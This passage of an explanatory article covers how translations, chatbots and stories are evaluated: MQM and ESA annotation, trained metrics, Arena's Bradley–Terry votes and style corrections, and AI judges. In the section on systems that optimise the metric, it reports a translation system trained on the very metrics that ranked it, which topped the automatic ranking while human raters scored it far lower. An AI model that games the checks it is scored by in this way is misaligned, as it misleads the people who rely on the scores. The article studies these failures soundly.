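The translation loses 6.1 points, while another that gets the facts right but has six awkward phrases loses 6. The weights of 5, 1 and 0.1 are a convention, and a reader who only needs to know when the meeting is would set them differently. Long passages also lose more points than short ones because they have more room for errors.

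MQM is slow and tiring. In 2025 WMT used it for only two of the 16 language pairs with human evaluation, and limited each document to 12 sentences to prevent fatigue.

Annotators also often disagree on what counts as an error. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), a study from Apple, compared three rounds of MQM annotation that WMT collected in 2023 for English–German and Chinese–English. It measured the overlap between rounds with F1, which is 1 if two annotators mark the same errors and 0 if they have none in common. F1 was 0.51 for errors of any kind, 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor errors and 0.10 for agreement that a passage had no errors.

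The poor agreement on minor errors matters more as systems improve, because minor errors are then most of what separates the best systems.

### Error span annotation

ESA is a compromise between the slider and MQM. The annotator marks errors without categorising them, then sets the slider. Kocmi and colleagues expect this score to be more reliable than one from the slider alone, because the annotator has just looked at the errors.

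In 2025, annotators took between 23 seconds per passage (English–Ukrainian) and 101 seconds (English–Italian). Neither their speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed. Agreement on the control task, measured by Pearson correlation, ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. Pearson correlation stays the same if one rater is stricter than another or uses a narrower part of the scale. Z-scores remove these same differences, so normalising could not have improved any of the correlations.

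Much of the variation in agreement probably comes from how widely the systems differ in quality. In Egyptian Arabic, nine of the 19 entries scored below 4 out of 100, apparently because many systems wrote in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and raters easily agree on such translations. In Chinese, all entries scored between 70 and 89, and agreement was 0.23. Ukrainian is an exception, with scores from 80 to 90 and an agreement of 0.64, but only two people rated the translations.

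A researcher who re-examined the Serbian annotations found invented words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. Serbian can be written in Cyrillic or Latin script, and the competition asked for Cyrillic. Some annotators marked every word of a Latin-script translation as an error, and their scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90.

Annotators under WMT conditions also seem to miss many errors. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Russian company Yandex, three professional linguists marked errors in 600 English–Russian translations. On average, one linguist marked 47% of the errors that another had found, whereas the WMT annotators had marked 12%.

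Some researchers have a program mark likely errors first, then ask people to correct the marks. According to earlier work that Almaghout and colleagues review, this raised the number of marked errors from 0.5 to 1.6 per passage and cut costs by 24%, partly because annotators could skip passages without errors. However, annotators may accept the program's marks too readily, which would make the human ratings less useful for testing that program or similar ones.

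### Several translations at once

Contrastive ESA shows several translations of a document side by side. The annotator reads the source once, and an error in one translation makes it easier to notice the same error in another. Each translation still gets its own score from 0 to 100, so researchers can average the scores instead of fitting a model to turn comparisons into a ranking. The scale has steps of 5 and a description for each range. For example, a score of 45 to 60 means that the translation conveys the main ideas but is usable only after substantial revision.

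Zouhar and colleagues tested these changes on English–Japanese translations from WMT25. With the new guidelines and scale but still one translation at a time, the average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, although annotators took slightly longer. In a larger test, professional translators rated nine systems and a human translation, with one to four versions on screen:

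| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Average gap between two annotators (points) | Stability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 0.797 |

Stability is the average rank correlation between a ranking based on part of the ratings and one based on all of them. Zouhar and colleagues recommend three translations, which took 31% less time than one. The time saving is clear, but almost all of it comes from going from one translation to two. The evidence for choosing three over two or four is weaker, because the differences are small and the test covered one language pair.

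Raters who see translations together may show the same range-equalising bias as listeners, since a translation can look worse beside a good one. Zouhar and colleagues found a small effect of this kind, about half a point on average. That is similar to the gap between the two best systems, but it mostly cancels out if the program groups translations at random.

The human translation's rank was less stable. It had ranked first in the official WMT25 evaluation for English–Japanese, 3.4 points ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In this test, which used different annotators and only some of the passages, it came fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three together, behind Gemini both times.

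WMT (2026) adopted contrastive ratings and planned to have people rate all systems except obviously bad ones. In 2025 the organisers had used automatic metrics to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation. To keep the cost down, the new procedure shows weaker systems less and less often as ratings come in. Strong systems may therefore increasingly appear next to other strong ones, in which case the half-point effect may no longer cancel out.

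### From BLEU to trained metrics

Zouhar and Kocmi found that 55 of 82 papers on translation models from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2025 included no human evaluation.

BLEU, published in 2002, was for many years the usual substitute for human rating. It calculates what share of the output's sequences of one, two, three and four words also appear in a reference, combines the four shares, and lowers the score if the output is too short. If the reference is "The meeting was moved to Tuesday" and a system writes "They postponed the session until Tuesday", the two share no sequence of two words, so the sentence scores zero despite being a good translation. Such cases partly average out over a whole test set.

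Trained metrics such as COMET and MetricX learn from the WMT ratings. Juraska and colleagues built MetricX-25 from Gemma 3, an open language model, in two stages. They first trained it on z-scores from direct assessment between 2015 and 2023, then on a mixture of MQM scores and raw slider ratings. They also added artificial examples of bad translations that are rare in the real data, such as fluent text unrelated to the source. A label in the input sets whether the model predicts an MQM score or a slider score. The first-stage data includes any distortion that the z-scores introduced, though the raw ratings in the second stage may correct some of it.

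In 2025, WMT's organisers did not trust trained metrics for Bhojpuri and Maasai and used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts shared words.

### Outliers and correlation

How well a metric seems to agree with people depends on which systems are compared. Suppose people give four good systems 80, 82, 84 and 86, and a metric gives them 84, 82, 86 and 80. The Pearson correlation is −0.4, so the metric is no help in choosing between them. If a very bad system that gets 20 from both is added, the correlation rises to 0.99, although the metric is no better at comparing the good systems. Kendall's tau is less sensitive to this outlier and rises from −0.33 to 0.2. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed in 2020 that such outliers had led researchers to trust metrics, including BLEU, too much.

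The same effect appears in *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), which scored about 80,000 machine translations of documents with three trained metrics that need no reference translation. The metrics' scores correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.87, mainly because all three separated usable translations from broken ones.

Kanojia and colleagues then compared the metrics with human ratings from WMT25. On the 1,409 translations that people rated best, MetricX-24 correlated with the human scores at 0.495, xCOMET at 0.166 and CometKiwi at 0.071. Some drop is unavoidable because the highest possible correlation is lower when translations are so close in quality, but these are also the translations that developers now need to compare.

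Outliers also cause problems when researchers combine metrics. Rescaling each metric so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1 pushes most systems close together near the top if one system is terrible. For AutoRank, the automatic ranking of WMT25, the organisers subtracted the median from each score and divided by the distance between the best system and the 25th percentile. A single very bad system then hardly affects the differences between the others.

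### Systems that optimise the metric

Many translation systems generate several candidates for each passage, score them with a metric and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called re-ranking. Others use a metric's score as a reward during training. Both methods can improve translations, but the metric's score rises more than the quality does.

Suppose a system produces ten equally good candidates and outputs the one a metric scores highest, and the metric's score for each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will be about 7.7 points too high on average. If researchers use the same metric to compare systems, this one gains about 7.7 points without translating any better. A different metric helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first metric's, and trained metrics tend to have similar errors because they learn from the same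 ratings.

The WMT25 organisers expected this. AutoRank combined two AI judges with three trained metrics. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that it might favour systems that use re-ranking, and noted that some teams had trained on scores from the same type of AI judge that AutoRank used.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a fairly small system with 7 billion parameters, came first in AutoRank for every language pair but one. Its developers trained it with rewards from a larger version of xCOMET, one of AutoRank's metrics, and from an AI judge that ran on a different model. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best with human raters, on six language pairs where AutoRank put Shy-hunyuan-MT first.

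| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT: human score (rank) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: human score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 78.7 (1–4) | 79.4 (1–4) |
| English–Chinese | 88.2 (2–4) | 83.8 (6–11) |
| English–Estonian | 70.3 (5–6) | 78.8 (2) |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 (5) | 77.6 (2) |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 (8–12) | 85.8 (2–4) |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 (11–16) | 60.6 (4) |

A range such as 8–12 means that the differences between those ranks were not statistically significant. The Egyptian Arabic result is probably so extreme because of the Modern Standard Arabic problem, which metrics easily miss.

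Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in every pair except English–Bhojpuri, where AutoRank used only chrF++. It came 21st in that pair's preliminary ranking, and people gave it 1.7 out of 100. In this case chrF++, a crude metric that the system's developers had not trained on, detected a complete failure.

Although Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained on metrics, people still rated it best in its category in ten language pairs. The category was limited to small, openly available systems. But its lead in the automatic ranking was much larger than its real advantage.

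Kanojia and colleagues ran into a more obvious form of the problem when they used metrics to build references for the ten WMT26 language pairs that had no human translation. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, and for each document they kept the version with the best combined rank on two metrics. A language-detection program flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, though nine of these, in Indonesian, were false alarms. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The metrics rewarded fluent text regardless of its language.

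Subtracting points for translations in the wrong language removed all these cases and hardly changed the metrics' scores. The resulting translations did well in the WMT26 human evaluation when the program had chosen a version from one of the strongest models. Otherwise they scored up to 17 points below the best competing systems.

### AI evaluators and human annotators

Some developers no longer rely on trained metrics. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the AI company Cohere, states that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human ratings. Cohere used an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, instead. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, reports that even open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, used as judges, matched human rankings of systems better than trained metrics did.

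Two studies from October 2026 compared AI judges with human annotators and reached different conclusions. Almaghout and colleagues gave four language models the annotators' instructions, without examples, and measured how well the errors they marked matched those marked by people. On the 2023 WMT data, the models' F1 with people was 0.39 to 0.44 for errors of any kind, compared with 0.51 between people. For major errors the best models came close to human agreement (0.43 against 0.45), but for minor errors they reached only 0.12 to 0.17, against 0.33. On some other tasks the models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. Almaghout and colleagues still consider both people and models unreliable in most settings.

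Popov and colleagues used newer models and put more work into the instructions. Their best version, ORBIT-MC, has three models mark errors separately and another model combine the results. They compared it with their professional linguists and with "assessors", native Russian speakers who had good English but no training in translation. In the table, F1 measures agreement with the linguists on errors, and the last column shows how often an evaluator agreed with them on which of two translations was better overall.

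| Evaluator | F1 for errors (%) | Same choice between two translations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Another linguist | 45.5 | 75.3 |
| Assessors, two translations side by side | 42.8 | 68.0 |
| Assessors, one translation at a time | 37.7 | 65.0 |
| WMT annotators | 20.6 | 42.7 |
| xCOMET | 24.3 | 58.3 |
| ORBIT-MC | 52.1 | 69.3 |

ORBIT-MC matched the linguists' error marks better than another linguist did, at about a twentieth of the cost. At choosing the better of two translations, it did worse than the linguist but better than the assessors. The low figure for WMT annotators may be partly due to ties, since people who mark few errors give many translations the same score.

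The two studies differ partly because they used different models, instructions and people for comparison. In Popov and colleagues' data, an AI judge can easily beat the WMT annotators without being as good as a linguist. The quality of the examples in the instructions also mattered. A simpler version of the judge had an F1 of 37.0 with examples from WMT annotators, compared with 39.3 with no examples. Examples that several linguists had agreed on improved it. The main results cover only English–Russian, but Popov and colleagues report that several of their design choices also helped in five other language pairs.

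AI judges may also have preferences that human raters don't share. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes how an AI judge called FACET ranked the entries in WMT's competition before the human scores were available. Translations that people had made by correcting machine output came first or second in every language pair they were entered in, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people had written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. The corrected versions may be more polished, but the judge may also favour translations that stay close to the structure of the source, as machine output tends to do, and penalise a human translator's freer choices.

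## Chatbots: public votes between two answers

Translation raters can check an output against its source text, but people ask chatbots for anything from recipes to computer programs, so no single list of errors fits all the answers. In 2023 the research organisation LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena, a public website where users write their own question and pick the better of two answers. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described the method in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), after the first 240,000 votes, and found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

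### How the site collects votes

A user types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The user may continue the conversation before voting. In 2023 and 2024, users could vote for either answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". After the vote, the site reveals the names and, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, draws new models for the next prompt. Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from influencing the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast after the names are revealed do not count.

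Some users ask the models for their names. Arena uses a language model to find these conversations, which make up less than 4% of votes, and removes them, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena also discards most repeats of very common prompts. Since September 2025, it has also discarded the votes of users who seem to choose arbitrarily.

In the text ranking, only the person who wrote the prompt votes on the two answers, so the votes can't be used to measure how much two people would agree on the same pair. WMT's control task measures such agreement for translation.

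### Bradley–Terry ratings

A model's share of wins depends on how strong its opponents were, the same problem that WMT had with rankings. Arena therefore gives each model a Bradley–Terry rating R, fitted so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

With equal ratings, A should win 50% of votes. If A leads by 200 points, the power of 10 is 10^(−0.5) = 0.316, so A should win 1/1.316, or about 76% of votes. A lead of 100 points predicts 64%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%.

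A program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 76 of 100 votes and B beats C in 64 of 100. A is then rated 200 points above B, and B 100 points above C, so A should win 85% of votes against C, even if the two have never been compared. To include ties, Chatbot Arena counted a win as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The votes determine only the differences between ratings, so Chatbot Arena fixed the level of the scale by setting one model, Mixtral 8x7B, to 1,114.

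People often call these numbers Elo ratings, after the chess system that Arena used at first, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) notes that ratings updated this way do not converge to the models' true strengths, whereas a fit to all the votes at once does.

Each rating has a confidence interval, which Arena uses to give each model a "rank spread". A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in the text ranking for 16–22 November 2026, with 1527 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, two points ahead of the tenth model. The formula predicts that the leader would win 53% of votes against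 the seventh model. Even large numbers of votes may not separate models this close. In September, IT之家 listed the top two at 1507 ± 5, from 27,189 votes, and 1505 ± 4, from 72,099, so their intervals overlapped.

### What the ratings assume

The formula gives each model one fixed strength, so it assumes that people's preferences between two models are stable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this on 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all between models that their developers had left unchanged. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose over time among votes from the same voter, although Chen and colleagues could identify voters only roughly, by network address.

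The stronger model's share of decisive votes, however, did not change in 2024. Users had become harder to please, but they still agreed on which model was better. This supports Arena's use of comparisons, but it also makes a rating a weak measure of user satisfaction. An average model from August 2024 would, by the formula, win about 78% of votes against one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

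The ratings also rely on preferences being transitive, meaning that if users prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Suppose users prefer A to B for its warmth, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its brevity, each time by 60 votes to 40. The fit gives all three models the same rating, so it predicts a 50–50 split for every pair instead of the actual 60–40.

Finally, models need comparable prompts. Random pairing helps, but models from different years answer different prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Arena now publishes a full list of retired models, and since July 2025 it has given more weight to votes on pairs that appear less often. Reweighting can correct for unequal numbers of votes, but it can't show how a retired model would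 have handled later prompts.

The prompts changed again in May 2026, when Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats with a single model. It interrupts some of these chats to ask the user to compare two answers. The chats contain longer and harder questions and more programming, but they also brought two new biases. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that gave the earlier answers. Arena added a term for each bias to the fit.

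### Length, formatting and tone

A vote does not record why the user preferred an answer. The user may have checked the facts, liked the layout or trusted the longer text. According to *Style Over Substance* (2025), raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating each aspect separately made AI judges more accurate, especially on facts, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings. Some newer sites collect more than votes, such as *DSArena* (2026), which also records users' reasons when they compare reports produced by data-analysis systems.

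Answer length has a large effect on votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival site where users compare answers during their normal chats. Answers 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction for style. They measured the difference in length between two answers as

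(tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

and added it to the Bradley–Terry fit, along with similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. The fit then estimates how many rating points each feature is worth. Suppose A leads B by 100 points and usually writes 600 tokens to B's 400, which makes the length difference 0.2. If the fit values a difference of 1 at 200 points, length accounts for 40 points of the lead, and A's expected share of wins at equal length falls from 64% to 59%.

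Length affected votes much more than formatting did. After the correction, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena later added emojis and tone to the correction. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking once the correction accounted for this.

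Scale AI also corrected for loading time, because users preferred answers that took longer to appear. The table shows how some models' ranks changed with each correction.

| Model | No correction | Length | Formatting | Loading time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
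| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

OpenAI's o3 gained four places from the formatting correction because it often returned plain text without headings or lists.

These corrections can remove real quality as well as bias. A worked explanation is longer than a bare answer and may also be better, and a model that reasons before it answers takes longer to respond. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate quality from bias in such cases, and propose randomised trials. Style also affects votes differently depending on the task, so in August 2025 Arena left the correction out of its default ranking of models that search the web.

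### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. Their program estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the ratings.

| Collection | Who judged | Removed to change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
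| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| MT-bench (80 fixed questions) | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two votes on Chatbot Arena, one GPT-4 version lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it overtook another GPT-4 version for first place. Such upsets have a large effect because each vote changes the ratings in proportion to how unexpected it is. A model that leads by 400 points should win 91% of the time, so one loss lowers its rating ten times as much as one win raises it.

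A program picked these two votes because removing them would do the most damage to the ranking, and removing two random votes would almost never matter. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. In the same test on basketball results, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. Confidence intervals do not fully solve the problem. Huang and colleagues also found rankings where the intervals showed a sole leader, but removing a small amount of data changed that. The MT-bench ranking was harder to change, perhaps because it used expert raters and carefully written questions. It also compared only six models, which makes close ties at the top less likely.

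Rankings based on human judgments were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on AI judgments. Rankings can also be manipulated deliberately, and Huang and colleagues cite work in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million changed the top ranks.

### Private tests and the dispute over them

Developers can put unreleased models on the site under codenames. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 such versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The one version Meta then made public took second place. Arena later said, in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this version had been customised "to optimize for human preference".

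Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result by chance, as re-ranking does with translation metrics. If a developer submits 20 identical copies of a model and each rating has a 95% confidence interval of ±20 points, the highest rating will be about 19 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them worked. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can withhold the lower score benefits from this noise.

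The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated variants of differing quality and found that the best of 20 scored about 50 points higher, although a summary in the same paper gives 100 points for 10 variants. Arena objected that the spread of quality in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimated that 50 tests add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in.

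New votes remove the luck, but a developer still benefits from having picked the version that Arena's users like best. Arena considers this a good thing because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues see it as fitting models to one audience. The effects of length and tone lend some support to their view, because a version can appeal to Arena's users without giving more accurate answers.

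Private tests also give developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7% and fully open-source models another 8.9%. Arena objected to the smaller figure and put the share of open models at 40.9%. That is close to the paper's combined 38.6%, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether the division is fair. Arena showed the strongest models more often to give users better answers.

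To test whether such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing shares of it. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts scored by an AI judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that the test used no human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores correlate at 98.6% with Arena's ratings. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on similar prompts, just as translation metrics overrate systems trained to score well on them.

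Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Cohere competes with the companies it criticised, and Arena earns money by selling evaluations to model developers.

Arena's current rules, in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several versions privately and withdraw them. Once a public model enters testing, though, its developer can't stop the test or hide the score. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the ranking. If Arena tested it privately first, its score stays "preliminary" until enough votes arrive after release. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three, but the rules include neither change. At least 20% of comparisons must be between two public models, so unreleased models could take part in up to 80%.

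### Votes, AI judges and benchmarks

AI judges can closely reproduce Arena's ranking, as the ArenaHard correlation shows, but people and AI judges can agree because both like the same style, so their agreement does not mean that either measures accuracy. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with measures of safety, world knowledge or the ability to follow instructions.

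Votes and benchmark scores can differ widely for the same model. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 the highest score on its index of benchmarks, 65, and gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44. In Arena's text ranking that month, Muse Wonder was fourth with 1511 points, eight points ahead of Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 was tied with Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena had added in February.

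Question difficulty probably explains much of the gap. When several models answer an everyday question correctly, users can only choose by style. On Scale AI's site, most prompts needed no more than high-school or undergraduate knowledge. Versions of Claude that reason at length before answering did better than the ordinary versions on hard prompts, but hard prompts were too rare to affect the overall ranking.

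Arena has responded with a separate ranking for expert-level questions, which make up 5.5% of its prompts and distinguish the models more clearly. It no longer relies on votes alone to rank agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Its agent ranking, launched in June 2026, also counts behaviour such as whether users download the files a model produces and how often they have to correct it.

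## Stories: expert readers, crowd workers and AI judges

A chatbot user can usually tell whether a recipe or computer program helped, but a short story has no such test. Someone who has read few stories may enjoy a plot that an editor finds stale, so researchers have to decide whose opinion they want. The Consensual Assessment Technique, a method from creativity research, treats experts' shared judgement as the best measure of a work's creativity. Most researchers who build story-writing systems have instead hired crowd workers, who cost less, and many now use AI judges.

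### Fourteen tests for a short story

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, applied the expert method to fiction. They started from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which psychologists use to score how many ideas a person has (fluency) and how varied (flexibility), unusual (originality) and detailed (elaboration) those ideas are. Eight experts (writers, writing teachers and graduate students of fiction) proposed 126 ways to judge a story under these four headings. The researchers merged the proposals into 14 yes-or-no questions, which make up the Torrance Test of Creative Writing.

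| Heading | What the tests cover | Example of what a rater decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Pacing, balance of scene and summary, literary devices, ending, coherence | Whether the ending feels earned |
| Flexibility | Perspective, emotion, plot turns | Whether the turns are both surprising and fitting |
| Originality | Theme, thought, form | Whether the story avoids clichés |
| Elaboration | Setting, characters, subtext | Whether the story has a meaning below the surface |

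The rater gives a written reason for each answer, and the story's score is its number of passes out of 14.

To try the test, Chakrabarty and colleagues took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and reduced each plot to one sentence. From each sentence, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story about as long as the original. Ten new experts, including writing professors and literary agents, read the stories in sets of four without knowing who had written them. Three experts judged each set. Judging a set took each expert two hours or more and cost $80.

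The magazine stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%. Agreement between the experts was moderate, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.41 and a range from 0.27 for coherence to 0.66 for subtext. They agreed better on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. Some of that correlation probably reflects the wide gap between the magazine stories and the rest, just as one very bad system raises a translation metric's correlation with human ratings.

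The same three models also served as judges on the test. Their answers agreed with the experts' majority no better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.016 for GPT-3.5, 0.035 for GPT-4 and −0.006 for Claude. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current AI judges.

The test also favors some kinds of stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that its designers came from literary fiction, and that a story can lose points for having a single viewpoint or a deliberately unresolved ending.

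### Crowd workers and teachers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, surveyed 45 papers on generated stories, poems and similar texts, and found that most left out crucial details of their crowd tasks. They also found that English teachers could tell generated stories from human ones by quality, but crowd workers could not, even those who passed strict screening. The workers' ratings improved when they saw generated text alongside human text. The human text probably serves as an anchor. Without it, workers may spread their ratings of generated stories over the whole scale, as listeners do with synthetic voices.

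Teachers seem to need this help less. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) had teachers rate 200 stories from GPT-2, an early language model, and then 200 human stories, without telling them the source. Three other teachers rated all 400 in mixed order. The teachers clearly preferred the human stories on everything except grammar, where the difference was small.

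Untrained readers also have trouble explaining their judgements. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), such readers did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's text from human writing, and some took the same feature of a story as evidence for opposite conclusions. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites evidence that crowd workers tend to judge a text's form more than its content.

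It is harder to say whether teachers do better because of their expertise or because they have practice in marking. In *The Next Chapter* (2023), crowd workers who had passed a reading test still disagreed widely about stories, and the researchers recommended using professional authors or teachers instead. But the workers had received only two rated examples and no training. Training would also not stop crowd workers from using language models to do their tasks. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers did so, which means some ratings collected as human may come from a model.

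A publisher who wants to know what the public will enjoy should still ask ordinary readers, since they make up most of the audience. Such a study needs more raters per story, because ordinary readers agree with each other less than experts do.

### An AI judge and 115 readers

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared ordinary readers with an AI judge and with simpler metrics. It used 100 stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 20 stories each for 100 other prompts from the same forum. The readers, 115 volunteers, saw one random story at a time and rated it from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions. The judge, Meta's open model Llama 3.3, did the same. Neither the readers nor the judge were told where a story came from.

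| Dimension | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity (a personal voice) | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness (achieves its aim) | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration (detail and depth) | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency (reads smoothly) | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility (varied perspectives) | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
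| Novelty (a fresh idea) | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality (avoids clichés) | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise (unexpected turns) | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness (answers the prompt) | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value (worth reading) | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity (overall) | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The readers' average scores for the two groups differed significantly only for authenticity and elaboration, and the AI stories scored higher on both. The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher in all 11 dimensions and gave every AI story full marks in six of those dimensions.

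Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge is strongly biased towards AI writing. The averages support this for novelty, where the judge's gap is 0.70 points and the readers' is 0.15, and for surprise, where the readers leaned towards the human stories. But for overall creativity the gaps are almost the same, 0.10 for the judge and 0.11 for the readers. The judge's creativity gap is statistically significant because the judge's scores vary so little, and the gap's true size is unclear because no story can score above 5.

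For the human-written stories, Tutone and colleagues also measured how closely the judge's ranking matched the readers', using a version of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties. The highest correlation was 0.31, for elaboration, and overall creativity had 0.23. The correlations for surprise (0.01), effectiveness, novelty and usefulness were not significantly different from zero.

The judge's creativity ratings also seem to measure something different from the readers'. They rose most clearly with elaboration and had no relation to surprise, whereas the readers' ratings rose most clearly with novelty, originality, surprise and value.

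The simpler metrics did no better. Most of their correlations with the readers' ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, which measures how little of a text's wording already appears on the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with the readers' creativity ratings. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29, between the readers' elaboration ratings and a measure of repetitive sentence structure.

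Part of this weak agreement comes from the readers. Each story had only 2.2 ratings on average, so the readers' scores contain a lot of noise. If two readers' ratings of the same story correlate at 0.3, for instance, the average of 2.2 ratings has a reliability of

(2.2 × 0.3) / (1 + 1.2 × 0.3) = 0.49

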